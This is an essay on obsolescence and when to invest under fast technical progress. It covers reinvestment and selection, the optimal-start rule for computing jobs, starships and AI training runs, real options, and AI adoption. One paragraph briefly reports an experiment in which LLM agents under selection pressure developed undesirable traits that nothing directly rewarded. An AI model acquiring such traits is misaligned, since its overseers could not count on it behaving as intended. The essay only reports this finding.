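# Obsolescence and the returns to waiting under rapid technological change

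## Reinvestment, depreciation and a moving frontier

Obsolescence is the loss of value that a working asset suffers because newer assets do the same work better or more cheaply. A five-year-old computer may run exactly as it did when new, yet sell for very little. This loss is minor where technology improves slowly. Where technology improves quickly, an investor might do better to wait, because the machines, ships or AI models on sale later will be better and cheaper. Economists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s. It also bears on who gets rich because, according to a long-standing argument, wealth gradually shifts to whoever reinvests the most.

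### Selection by accumulation

Two firms of equal size each earn 20% a year on their capital, compounded continuously. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other pays half to its owners and so grows at 10%. After 20 years the first firm has multiplied its capital by e⁴, or about 54.6, and the second by e², or about 7.4. The first is then about 7.4 times as large as the second and holds 88% of their combined capital, even though both earned the same rate of return.

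The two firms differ only in their reinvestment rate, the share of income that a firm or agent puts back into assets instead of consuming or paying out. Selection here means that those whose strategies earn and retain more gain a larger share of wealth, whether or not anyone intends it. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that realised profits decide which firms survive, however the firms came by them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a survey of the later literature, opens with the passage in which he makes this argument.

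Much of that literature is about whether markets reward rational behaviour, which depends heavily on saving. In one model that Blume and Easley describe, a trader who saves at the highest rate and spreads the savings across assets according to the true odds of each paying out ends up with all the wealth. But a rational trader can disappear from the market if over-optimistic rivals bid up asset prices, because the trader may respond by consuming more now and saving less. Similarly, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited cushion of retained earnings, which a long enough run of losses will use up.

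Selection can also work through copying. In the experiment of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 agents built on large language models answer arithmetic problems for profit, each with slightly different standing instructions. The experiment replaces each bankrupt agent with an altered copy of one of the five most profitable. The agents developed undesirable traits that nothing in the set-up directly rewarded. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such adaptation could be much faster in software than in living things, because developers can rewrite and recombine software almost at will. In the two-firm case, wealth still moves between the firms even though neither is copied and neither fails.

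The argument needs strong assumptions, such as that both firms go on earning 20% however large they grow. Early formal versions got a similar result by holding prices fixed and giving every firm the same technology. Blume and Easley showed that once prices respond to who owns the capital, inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) adds that markets can fail to favour agents with correct beliefs when, among other things, consumption grows too quickly, as it might well do in a technological boom.

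The assumption that matters most for timing is that a dollar reinvested early is worth at least as much as a dollar reinvested late. In the baseline, every dollar earns the same 20% a year whenever it is invested, so a dollar invested at the start grows to about $55 by year 20, while one invested in year 10 grows to only about $7.40. Fast technical progress puts this assumption in doubt, because a dollar spent in year 10 would buy far better machines, and by then the early machines would have lost most of their value.

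### A machine that never breaks

Assets lose value through physical depreciation when they wear out or break. They can also lose value through obsolescence, even without wear or damage.

Suppose a machine costs $100, does 100 units of work a day, needs no repairs and costs nothing to run, and the amount of work a dollar's worth of new machinery can do doubles every 18 months. Eighteen months after the purchase, $50 buys a new machine that does 100 units a day, so nobody will pay more than $50 for the old one. After three years it is worth $25, and after six years a little over $6. It still does 100 units a day, so the whole loss in value comes from obsolescence rather than physical depreciation.

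The OECD's 2009 manual *Measuring Capital* treats obsolescence as typically a loss in an asset's value rather than in the physical service it gives. The manual also allows a wider sense, in which a machine that uses a lot of energy becomes obsolete because energy prices rise. The narrower sense, in which the loss comes from newer and better assets, is the useful one for deciding when to invest.

Some real assets come close to the imaginary machine. The OECD manual cites a 2007 study of personal computers by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, who found that age itself took almost nothing off the resale price once they had allowed for obsolescence. Their data covered only computers that were resold, so they would have missed those that failed early. A trained AI model comes even closer, because its weights, the numbers that training fixes, do not wear out. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*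 (2026) bases its theory on the assumption that a model loses value whenever a competitor's model improves, so it can become obsolete with every weight unchanged. This effect is assumed rather than measured, though its direction seems plausible.

Obsolescence and physical wear are harder to separate in AI hardware. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), newer equipment makes existing servers obsolete fairly quickly, and heat may also raise the failure rate of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. When a server loses half its value, the cause may be obsolescence, wear, or both.

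Published depreciation figures combine several causes, so they do not show how much is due to obsolescence alone. The United Nations' *Capital account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 rules for national accounts, defines depreciation as the fall in the value of fixed assets from physical deterioration, normal obsolescence and normal accidental damage. Ahmad, Aspden and Schreyer (2005), in *Obsolescence and Depreciation*, distinguish more causes, including one they call exhaustion, in which an asset loses value because it is closer to retirement, even if it works as well as ever.

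National accountants have also argued for years over whether depreciation should include the fall in price of a whole class of assets. The OECD manual leaves it out, on the ground that depreciation should measure what it takes to keep productive capacity intact. The statisticians Peter Hill and Erwin Diewert have defended a measure that includes expected falls of this kind, because it tracks what it takes to keep the owner's purchasing power intact. The two measures differ widely for the machine that never breaks, whose owner spends nothing to keep 100 units of capacity but loses half of the original $100 in 18 months.

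Selection concerns shares of wealth, measured by purchasing power, so the 20% in the two-firm baseline has to be what remains after obsolescence. A firm that earns 20% a year before obsolescence, on machines that lose half their value every 18 months, is getting poorer, and reinvesting all of its earnings would only slow the decline.

### Vintages and the rate of improvement

The frontier is the best technology that anyone can buy or build at a given date. Its rate of improvement, written g, is the continuous yearly rate at which a dollar spent on new capital buys more capability. People more often quote a doubling time, and the conversion is short:

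g = ln 2 ÷ doubling time in years

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* uses a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. This gives a continuously compounded growth rate, g, of 0.693 ÷ 1.5, or about 46% a year, so a dollar buys about 59% more computing power after one year. The inverse, 1/g, is the time capability per dollar takes to grow by a factor of e, roughly 2.7. Here it is a little under 2.2 years, which agrees with the 2.17 years in *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation.

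A single symbol can represent both cheaper machines and better machines. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, explains why with two imaginary economies. In one, the machines never change, but making them takes less and less labour, so they get cheaper. In the other, each machine takes as much labour to make as before, but newer machines produce more. Someone who looked only at totals and price indexes could not tell the two economies apart. The machines themselves may differ visibly, as a jet does from a propeller plane, but an investor who wants to know what a dollar will buy next year can treat the two cases alike.

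This also lets economists measure g from the price of equipment of constant quality relative to consumer goods. In *Accounting for Growth*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001) estimate that this relative price fell by about 4% a year in the United States after the Second World War. At that pace, capability per dollar takes about 17 years to double, and a machine that never breaks loses only about 4% of its value in a year. The average includes both computers and equipment that improves much more slowly. Still, the gap between 4% and 46% suggests why buyers of computers had to think about timing when most buyers of machinery could ignore it.

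The vintage of a piece of capital is the date it was built, which fixes the technology in it. Vintage differs from age in the sense of past use. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a car of 1999 vintage that is new in 2000. Vintage matters because much technical progress is embodied, meaning that a firm can get it only by buying new capital. Solow's example is the jet engine, whose design did not raise productivity until airlines bought jet aircraft. Disembodied progress also improves the capital already in place, as when a better way of organising a workshop helps an old lathe as much as a new one.

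Early buyers fall behind when progress is embodied in new machines, but not when it is purely disembodied, because then their machines improve along with everyone else's. Many cases lie in between. Solow had heard that engineers design much chemical technology to be retrofitted to old equipment, and if retrofitting is cheap, the date of purchase matters little.

AI systems inside companies are another mixed case. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when firms should adopt AI, uses a parameter ρ (rho) for how much of the later improvement at the frontier an installed system captures. ρ is high for a modular system, in which the firm can swap one AI model for the next, and low if every upgrade means a new supplier, a redesign of people's work or a rebuild of the surrounding software. If a firm captures half the rate of improvement, the frontier pulls away from it at half the speed,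 and an asset that would have lost half its value in 18 months takes three years to do so. Two firms facing the same g can therefore have very different amounts of obsolescence.

### Waiting is not consuming

A firm can decline to buy machines this year and still reinvest, as the conventions of national accounting show. In the United Nations chapter, saving is the part of disposable income that its owner does not spend on consumption. It has to go into assets of some kind, including cash, or into repaying debt.

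We can therefore add a third firm to the baseline. It retains all its earnings, as the first firm does, but puts the money into short-term government bonds and plans to buy machines later. Its reinvestment rate is 100%. Its savings are liquid, meaning that it can turn them into new capital at any time without much loss. The firm that paid out half of its earnings doesn't have this option, because its owners have that money and may already have spent it.

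How the third firm fares depends on g and on what it gives up while it waits. If the first firm's machines lose value fast enough, the third can overtake it with a single well-timed purchase. But it can also wait too long. A firm that saved everything in bonds at 4% and never bought a machine would fall behind even the second firm, which pays out half and still grows at 10%.

How much to save and when to spend the savings on machines are separate decisions, and fast progress most directly affects the second. Evidence that early buyers of AI chips lost money, for example, would not show that people who consume their income come out ahead. It might show only that wealth moves from savers who buy early to savers who wait. In that case, selection would still favour a high reinvestment rate but would no longer favour buying early.

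A single investor can avoid investing in the current vintage much more easily than a whole economy can, because one firm's waiting may well finance another firm's building. A firm that keeps its money in a bank deposit has in effect lent it to the bank, and as the United Nations chapter notes, whatever one party borrows another must lend.

### The three positions

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development and economic growth far beyond past rates. During a takeoff, g could become very high, so assets bought at the start might be obsolete within months, but owners of the right assets could make very large profits.

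There are three competing views of what rapid progress means for early investors. The first is that they would do better to wait, because a later start beats any fixed commitment that lasts longer than 1/g. The second is that they suffer no special loss, because buyers who foresee obsolescence allow for it in the price they pay and in user cost, the yearly earnings that a unit of capital needs to cover interest, wear and obsolescence. The third is that building early is better, because progress compounds on what investors have already built or comes from the act of building.

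## The case for waiting: long projects overtaken by later starts

The argument that waiting wins is easiest to follow for a project with a deadline. A research group has a fixed sum of money, can spend it only once, and wants as much computing as possible by some date T. If it buys machines today, they can run for the whole period, but they are today's machines. If it buys at a later date S, each dollar gets e^(gS) times as much capability, where g is the rate of frontier improvement, but the machines then have only T − S left to run. The work done by the deadline is proportional to

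(T − S) × e^(gS)

Suppose the group puts off its purchase by one more day. The run loses a day, which is a fraction 1/(T − S) of the whole. The machines get better by a fraction g, with g now expressed per day. When the deadline is far away, one day is a tiny part of the run and the better machines are worth more than the lost day. When the deadline is close, the lost day matters more. The gain and the loss are equal when

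T − S = 1/g

The derivative of the work with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is positive while more than 1/g remains and negative afterwards, so the work is greatest when the group starts with 1/g left. A group whose deadline is less than 1/g away therefore does the most work by buying at once, and any other group does the most by waiting until 1/g is left. Under this waiting rule, a later start beats any fixed commitment that lasts longer than 1/g.

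The best length of run is 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times, whatever the budget. A later deadline only moves the start. At 4% a year, the post-war average for American equipment, 1/g is 25 years, and few purchases commit a buyer for that long. At 46% a year, the rate for computers, it is about 26 months.

A run that misses the best length, 1/g, by a moderate amount still achieves most of the maximum. A run of length L achieves gL × e^(1 − gL) of the maximum, so one twice the best length achieves 74% of it and one half the best length achieves 82%. The loss is severe only when a project is several times too long or too short.

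### Finishing a fixed job sooner

Many projects have a fixed amount of work to do instead of a fixed deadline, and the aim is to finish early. Let N be the time the job would take on a machine bought today. After a wait of s, the same money buys a machine e^(gs) times as fast, so the job ends at

s + N × e^(−gs)

Waiting brings the finish forward as long as the run, N × e^(−gs), would take more than 1/g. The group finishes soonest if it starts when the run would take exactly 1/g, which means waiting (1/g) × ln(gN) and finishing at (1/g) × [1 + ln(gN)]. If N is already below 1/g, the formula gives a negative wait, and the group finishes soonest by starting now.

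Chris Gottbrath and four colleagues at the University of Arizona's Steward Observatory worked this out for computers in 1999, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke. Its first footnote gives the writing time as two days, and the paper recommends that researchers spend the waiting period at the beach. Its algebra is sound, though, and assumes a fixed budget, a single purchase and an 18-month doubling time, so 1/g is the same 26 months.

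For a job that would need 60 months on a machine bought today, the best wait is 26 × ln(60/26), or about 22 months. The job then takes 26 months on the better machine and ends in month 48, a year before a group that started immediately would finish. The waiting group could wait nearly 52 months and still finish at the same time as the group that started immediately. The formulas give the following results for jobs of other sizes.

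| Length of job on today's machine | Best wait | Run after purchase | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | 20 months | month 20 |
| 41 months | 12 months | 26 months | month 38 |
| 60 months | 22 months | 26 months | month 48 |
| 120 months | 40 months | 26 months | month 66 |
| 240 months | 58 months | 26 months | month 84 |

Doubling the size of the job delays the finish by one doubling time, 18 months. A job that would take 20 years on today's machine can therefore be finished seven years from now, including nearly five years of waiting, if progress holds up during the wait.

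Waiting for a faster computer makes sense only if it shortens the run by more than the length of the wait, however slow the original machine later looks. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, recalled running a computation for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. A three-year-old home computer that cost $400 could later do the same work in under two hours. Starting in 1982 was still the right choice under the rule, because one year is well short of 26 months. With an 18-month doubling time, no delay could have produced the answer sooner.

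### Starships

A starship fits the rule more closely than a computer does, because its crew cannot upgrade the engine on the way. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", travellers take 500 years to reach Alpha Centauri and find it already settled by people who left Earth after them. Marc Millis of the Tau Zero Foundation, which promotes interstellar flight, calls the general worry the incessant obsolescence postulate. Under the postulate, as described in *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (Millis 2010), a later probe will always arrive sooner and with more modern equipment, no matter when the earlier one leaves, so nobody would ever have a reason to go if it held without limit.

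Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, showed that a starship risks being overtaken by a later one only if it leaves before a certain date. The calculation is the same as for the fixed computing job, with distance in place of computing work. Kennedy's example is a trip to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. According to the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), growth of about 1.4% a year makes it best to leave in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years. A faster ship would overtake one that left earlier, and a ship that left later would arrive later because its extra speed would not make up for the extra delay.

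At the best departure date, the trip should last 1/g, where g is the annual growth rate of speed. The 1.4% is the growth rate of available power. A moving ship's energy rises with the square of its speed, so speed grows only as the square root of power, at about 0.7% a year, and 1/g comes to 144 years. *The Wait Calculation* (Kennedy, 2013), a follow-up paper, treats the growth rate in this way. Using 1.4% for g would give about 71 years, half of Kennedy's figure.

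The older paper's other numbers fit this reading. In an extract reproduced by Centauri Dreams, Kennedy has the attainable speed doubling every 100 years, which is the same 0.7% a year. If speed itself grew by 1.4% a year, it would double every 50 years. The starting speed is 150 kilometres per second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. The formula for a fixed job then gives a wait of a little under 640 years and a trip of 144 years.

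The later paper also varies the starting speed. If the present speed is one twenty-thousandth of the speed of light, a tenth of the earlier figure, the best wait rises to 967 years and the total to 1,111 years, but the journey still takes 144 years. Faster growth shortens the journey, to about 100 years if power grows at 2%.

Kennedy argues that waiting past the calculated date for a breakthrough would be irrational, because a discovery large enough to justify the delay is unlikely and because an earlier departure may turn out better if growth rates change. The second reason is sound if growth slows, since people who relied on the old forecast will have waited too long. But faster growth favours a later departure, so the advice depends mostly on the judgement that such a breakthrough is unlikely.

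The growth rate is a weak point in the calculation. Millis found average growth of 1.89% a year in 27 years of data on world energy production, with a standard deviation of 1.73 percentage points. He had meant to redo the waiting calculation in terms of energy but did not finish in time. A rough version can assume that the ship's mass and the share of energy that goes to spaceflight stay constant. Speed then grows at half the rate of energy, and the longest trip worth starting is about 107 years at the average rate. It falls to about 56 years if growth is one standard deviation above the average, and rises to about 1,250 if growth is one standard deviation below. That range is too wide to be of much use for fixing a launch date, though the calculation does show that a date exists.

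Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used a faster growth rate and allowed for the speed of light. Heller estimated the rate from the speed of an 1804 steam locomotive, about one metre per second, and that of the Voyager 1 probe, which was leaving the solar system at 17 kilometres per second in 2015. Between the two, speed grew by 4.72% a year, doubling every 15 years, which makes 1/g just under 22 years. At this growth rate, anyone who can already reach a star within 22 years gains nothing by waiting for a faster ship.

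Speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, so Heller assumes that the probe's kinetic energy keeps growing at the historical pace and calculates its speed from that. The correction is tiny for a nearby star. If a probe launched today would take 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, the correction shortens the best wait from 33.1 to 32.8 years, and the probe arrives about 55 years from now in either case. For a target about ten light years away, the best departure speed falls from 46% to 40% of the speed of light, because each further increase in energy adds less speed.

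For Alpha Centauri, waiting stops helping once a probe can travel at 19.6% of the speed of light. Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to push gram-sized sails with lasers, aims for almost exactly this speed. The threshold rises with distance. Heller finds that if Starshot reached 20% of light speed and kept improving at the historical rate, the best launch to Sirius, 8.6 light years away, would come 13 years later at 36%. For 70 Ophiuchi, 16.6 light years away, it would come 25 years later at 57%.

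These thresholds rest on a trend that may already have ended. Heller does not claim that it will continue, and notes that on the trend alone craft would not reach 20% of light speed until 2191. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Incentive Trap* (2017) argued that Voyager 1's speed should be plotted at its launch in the 1970s, not in 2015, and that craft leaving Earth have not become appreciably faster since the 1960s. Moving the endpoint to the launch year, 1977, raises past growth to almost 6% a year, but four decades of almost no growth follow. If g is now close to zero, 1/g is enormous and a slow ship loses nothing by leaving today.

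### Training runs for AI models

Computing has improved more steadily than spaceflight, and a training run, the long computation that sets an AI model's weights, can take months. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, asked how long such a run could sensibly last. They imagined a developer who must finish by a deadline and wants the most computing per dollar, the same problem that opened this section.

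With better chips as the only source of progress, g is 0.281 a year, from a doubling time of 2.46 years, and the longest sensible run is about 3.6 years. But a developer who waits may gain in other ways. Budgets for training had been growing at a continuous rate of about 1.03 a year, enough to multiply them by 2.8 annually. Algorithms had been improving too, at 0.541 a year, so that the same computing produced better results. If the developer fixes chips, budget and method on the first day, the rates simply add up. The current version of the report gives these limits:

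| What improves during the wait | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Growth rate per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | Yes | no single rate | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | No | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

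The report's headline limit of 14 to 15 months corresponds to the 1.2-year case. Parts of its text still have a lower limit of 2.5 months, which does not match the corrected table.

When the developer must buy all its chips on the first day, growing budgets cut the limit from 3.6 years to 9.1 months, because a later start means a bigger purchase. When the developer can pause the run, save its state and resume on a larger set of chips, the limit returns to 3.6 years, because the developer can spend next month's money on next month's chips and run them until the deadline whether or not training has already begun. In the algebra, a day's delay raises the opening budget by exactly the amount that would have arrived that day anyway, so the two terms cancel. The only reason left to wait is that the money already in hand would buy better chips later.

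Better algorithms bring back the incentive to wait if the developer must choose a training method at the start and keep it throughout the run. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026, and Sebastian DeLorenzo's solution to it gives 10.2 months. Growing budgets matter again, though indirectly, because most of the money arrives late in the run. A developer who delays the start therefore gives up only the small early part of the computing, while the better method improves all the computing that remains.

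Renting changes the problem more thoroughly, because a renter pays for hours of computing rather than for chips, so a dollar spent early buys no extra running time. As prices fall, it is cheapest to wait until just before the deadline and then run a huge number of chips briefly. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not cover a renter who needs only a small fraction of the available capacity. They did not pursue this case because in 2022 several developers of the largest models, such as Google and Meta, owned their hardware.

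Another objection is that developers rarely work to a fixed deadline. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many laboratories start runs at different times, and that in any given quarter the laboratory releasing the model trained with the most computing will be the one whose run was closest to the best length. As in Alchian's argument about profits, nobody needs to have done the calculation for this result to hold. It does assume that computing per dollar decides success, and, judging by the formula for a run of the wrong length, selection would probably be weak for a laboratory that is only moderately off.

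Epoch AI later estimated the limit at 8.6 months (90% confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). This estimate accounts for progress in chips, at 1.35 times a year, and in algorithms, at 3 times a year (range 2 to 6). Most of the change from the earlier 1.2 years comes from the revised figure for algorithms. The 2022 figure was based on computer vision research that predated most work on large language models, and Sevilla and colleagues had already suspected it was too low.

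The newer estimate leaves out growing budgets, on the assumption that developers can probably add chips partway through a run. The case from May 2026 suggests that this assumption is not quite safe. Using the newer rates for chips and algorithms in the equation, with the old growth rate for budgets, gives a limit of between six and seven months, which is still within Epoch's interval but near the bottom.

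Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models released since 2020 that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, that growth may slow unless developers use more chips to make up the difference.

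### Do developers behave this way?

In 2023 a student working with Epoch's researchers compared the model with data on actual training runs. The initial dataset had 746 runs, but most had no recorded length, and only 95 were usable. The longest, from 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded only the shortest limit proposed by then, 5.4 months, which assumed faster progress in algorithms than the 2022 report had.

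The record fitted the reasoning behind the limits much less well. On average, developers had used chips that were 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing per second they got for each dollar. If they had been giving up running time to wait for better hardware, the shorter runs in a given year should have used the better chips. That pattern appeared only in 2016, for which there were four runs. New chips came out only every year or two, so a developer who delayed a run of a few weeks would usually have found the same chips on sale. People at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they did not plan around future hardware because it was too hard to predict.

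In the test, longer runs also got much more computing per dollar, which the student took as evidence that developers were not trying to maximise it. Some of the correlation is automatic, since a chip that runs for twice as long does twice as much work for the same purchase price. The model also predicts this correlation for runs far below the limit, where extra time is still worth more than better chips. The test is therefore strong evidence that developers did not choose the length of a run by this calculation, but only weak evidence against the idea that runs beyond the limit waste money.

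Epoch's reply made much the same distinction. One of its researchers wrote that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, but that a ceiling of about a year should still roughly hold while hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Under the formula, with a limit of 8.6 months, a 90-day run, about as long as Meta's for Llama 3, achieves roughly two-thirds of the possible effective computing per dollar. Giving up the other third to release the model months earlier could easily be worthwhile.

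The data in the 2023 test are now old, and the longest training runs have become longer since. When runs lasted weeks, a nine-month limit could not constrain them. A case where developers could profitably train for a year but chose not to would be a fairer test of the limit.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that a project has no value until the deadline or the finish. That is true of a starship and nearly true of a training run, but a factory machine earns money from its first day, and a buyer who waits gives up those earnings. Interest, on the other hand, favors waiting. If the buyer's money earns a continuous rate r until the purchase, the work done by the deadline becomes proportional to (T − S) × e^((g + r)S), and the longest sensible commitment falls from 1/g to 1/(g + r). For the firm that keeps its savings in bonds at 4% while computers improve at 46% a year,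 the limit falls only from 26 months to 24. Growth in an AI developer's budget cancels out of the calculation, but interest does not, because the firm earns it only on money it has not yet spent.

The assumption that the owner cannot upgrade along the way matters more. Suppose an asset already in place captures a share ρ of the improvement at the frontier, the parameter used in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*. The work it does then grows over time at the rate ρg, and the same maximisation gives a longest sensible commitment of

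−ln(1 − ρ) ÷ (ρg)

The limit approaches 1/g, the original rule, as ρ approaches zero. It is 1.39/g when ρ is 0.5, so a 26-month limit becomes 36 months. The same limit becomes more than five years when ρ is 0.9, and it disappears as ρ approaches one. ρ is somewhere in the middle for an AI developer who can add chips to a run but not replace its training method, and zero for a crew halfway to Barnard's Star.

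The rule also treats the asset as worthless once the job is over, but owners can sell computers or put them to other work. If the group can resell its machines at the market price, as with the machine that never breaks, the job costs it only their fall in value. Over a run of length 1/g, the machines lose 63% of their purchase price, and the run yields only 58% as much computing per dollar of lost value as a very brief run on a great many machines just before the deadline. Resale therefore favours short runs, as renting does, until the job can no longer be split among more machines or the group cannot raise the money for them. For an owner with a steady supply of jobs, the relevant test is whether the machine earns enough each year to cover its loss of value, rather than the 1/g threshold.

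Millis points out that being overtaken is a problem only for those who want to arrive first. It doesn't matter to people who want to leave Earth as soon as possible, or who are sending a self-sufficient colony with no particular destination. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Millis gives his launch dates as wide ranges, and Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate alter the results dramatically. Sevilla and colleagues count uncertainty as a further reason not to commit money for long periods.

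Finally, waiting helps only if the technology keeps improving whether or not the person who waits does anything. The Arizona astronomers could safely assume this because other people's purchases paid for better computers. The reader with the 1982 computation made the same point on Centauri Dreams, saying that waiting worked for someone who did not make the hardware, but that the sales that drove progress would have collapsed if every buyer had waited. A civilisation that delays its first starship for 635 years has nobody else to develop the technology. Kennedy replied in the same discussion that innovations follow from the overall growth of the economy. That may be true of the energy supply, but it is harder to believe of engines that nobody has built or flown. A leading AI developer that waited could rely on other companies to improve the chips, but it would have to make some of the progress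 in algorithms itself.

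## The case for waiting when the future is uncertain and spending cannot be undone

The waiting rule assumes that the buyer knows g, the rate of frontier improvement, but real buyers have to guess it. Economists have a stronger argument for delay, based on uncertainty. This argument can hold even if machines never get better or cheaper, and even if they earn money from their first day, a possibility the waiting rule ignores. It requires that the buyer learns something by waiting and cannot recover the money once it is spent.

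Suppose a machine costs $100, this year or next, and has no resale value. A firm that buys now earns $10 this year. Later earnings depend on demand, which the firm will know in a year's time. They will then be worth either $180 or $60, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the expected profit from buying now is

10 + (½ × 180 + ½ × 60) ÷ 1.1 − 100 = $19.09

A firm that invests whenever expected benefits exceed costs would therefore buy. But if it waits a year, it can buy in the good case and walk away in the bad one, which is worth

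½ × (180 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = $36.36

By waiting, the firm gives up the first year's $10. It saves $9.09 by paying a year later, and avoiding an even chance of a $40 loss is worth another $18.18 today, so the net gain is $17.27. If the firm could resell the machine for $100 in the bad case, or if the year brought no news about demand, buying now would be better by 91 cents.

Raising the good outcome alone does not affect the timing. An increase from $180 to $280 adds $45.45 to the value of both buying now and waiting, so waiting keeps its $17.27 advantage. Spreading the outcomes further apart around the same average makes waiting more attractive. With outcomes of $200 and $40, the expected profit from buying now is still $19.09, but the value of waiting rises from $36.36 to $45.45.

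Economists call the right to invest later a real option because, as with a financial option, its holder can take a gain and decline a loss. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated the option's value for an irreversible project whose benefits and costs fluctuate continuously. Their simulations showed that, for reasonable parameter values, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the approach at length in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

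A simpler version with a fixed cost, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also uses, shows where a factor of two can come from. If benefits grow at an average rate a with volatility σ, and the discount rate is r, the firm should invest once the ratio of benefits to cost reaches β ÷ (β − 1), where β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + aβ − r = 0

With r at 10% and a at 2.5%, the required ratio is 1.33 even without volatility, because growing benefits alone justify some delay. It rises to 2 at a volatility of about 22% a year and to 2.9 at 40%. The formula works only if a is below r. If a firm's benefits grew as fast as computing power per dollar, at 46% a year, there would be no best date to invest, because waiting another year would always look worthwhile.

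### Waiting for the next version

In 1976 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that a firm may sensibly refuse a machine better than its own because it expects further improvements soon and does not want to be stuck with one that will quickly be out of date. Slow adoption can therefore come from confidence that a technology will improve, as well as from doubt about it.

Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman formalized this in 1984. In their model, a firm knows what today's best technology is worth but not when a better one will arrive. It buys when the gap between its own technology and the best available passes a threshold, and otherwise it waits. Hoppe (2002) points out in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, a survey of such models, that the announcement of a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology. If discoveries become rare, however, a firm may buy a technology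 it passed over years before, because it no longer has much to gain by waiting.

Later models also made the size of the next improvement uncertain. In a 1998 model by Farzin and colleagues, the firm can adopt only once, and it should hold out for a better technology than a simple comparison of benefits and costs would require. Ulrich Doraszelski found that this remains true when the firm can switch technologies several times, up to a limit. He also argued that firms may wait for an invention to mature, and offered this as an explanation for delays in the American steel industry. According to Hoppe, the basic oxygen furnace, a much better way to make steel, was available in 1949, but the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of the country's capacity. These dates fit Doraszelski's explanation, but inertia could also explain the delay.

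*Investment in technological innovations* (Grenadier and Weiss, 1997) considers a firm that faces a sequence of innovations whose timing and profitability are uncertain. The firm has four possible strategies, including skipping a generation. A simplified example with a known arrival date and no interest shows how they compare. The first generation costs $100 and earns $40 a year. The second arrives in a year, also costs $100 and earns $70 a year, and its arrival cuts the price of the first to $30. The firm will close after six years.

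| Strategy | What the firm buys | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | First generation now | $140 |
| Laggard | First generation in a year, at $30 | $170 |
| Compulsive | First generation now, second in a year | $190 |
| Leapfrog | Second generation in a year | $250 |

Leapfrogging is the best strategy because the first generation would earn only $40 before its replacement arrived, far less than its price. Buying the first generation and keeping it would be best if the second took three years to arrive, and the laggard strategy would be best if the second cost $300.

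Grenadier and Weiss also allow for learning, so that a firm that adopts one innovation gets more out of the next. In the example, if experience with the first generation raises earnings from the second by more than $12 a year, the compulsive buyer does better than the leapfrogger, even though the first machine on its own loses $60. A firm may therefore have good reason to buy something it knows will soon be obsolete, provided it cannot learn the same things more cheaply.

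### Deploy, pilot or wait

A small trial might be the cheaper way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a preprint from September 2026, considers a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. The author, Gaurav Tewari, works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects. The paper is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

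In the model, a firm's surplus in each of two periods is its own capability, k, multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. Today's frontier is m₀, and μ is the average the firm expects for the next period. Full deployment has a cost I that the firm cannot recover, and running the system adds d to its capability. The installed system then captures a share ρ of the improvement at the frontier without a second outlay of this kind. With δ as the discount factor, deploying now is worth

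km₀ − I + δ(k + d)[m₀ + ρ(μ − m₀)]

A firm that waits sees the new frontier before deciding, and deploys only if the surplus then exceeds the cost. A firm that runs a pilot has the same choice later, but it pays p now, earns nothing from operations, and adds ℓ to its capability.

Faster expected progress makes deploying now less attractive relative to waiting if

k × (probability that deploying later will pay) > ρ(k + d)

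A firm that waits gets the full benefit of a better frontier, but only if it later deploys, while a firm that has already deployed always gets a share ρ of the improvement. If the firm learns nothing from running the system (d = 0), k cancels out, and faster progress strengthens the case for waiting when the probability of deploying later exceeds ρ. For example, if that probability is 60%, faster progress favors waiting more strongly when an installed system would capture less than 60% of the improvement.

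The preprint also derives a level of ρ above which deploying now beats both alternatives:

(value of the better alternative − value of deploying with ρ = 0) ÷ [δ(k + d)(μ − m₀)]

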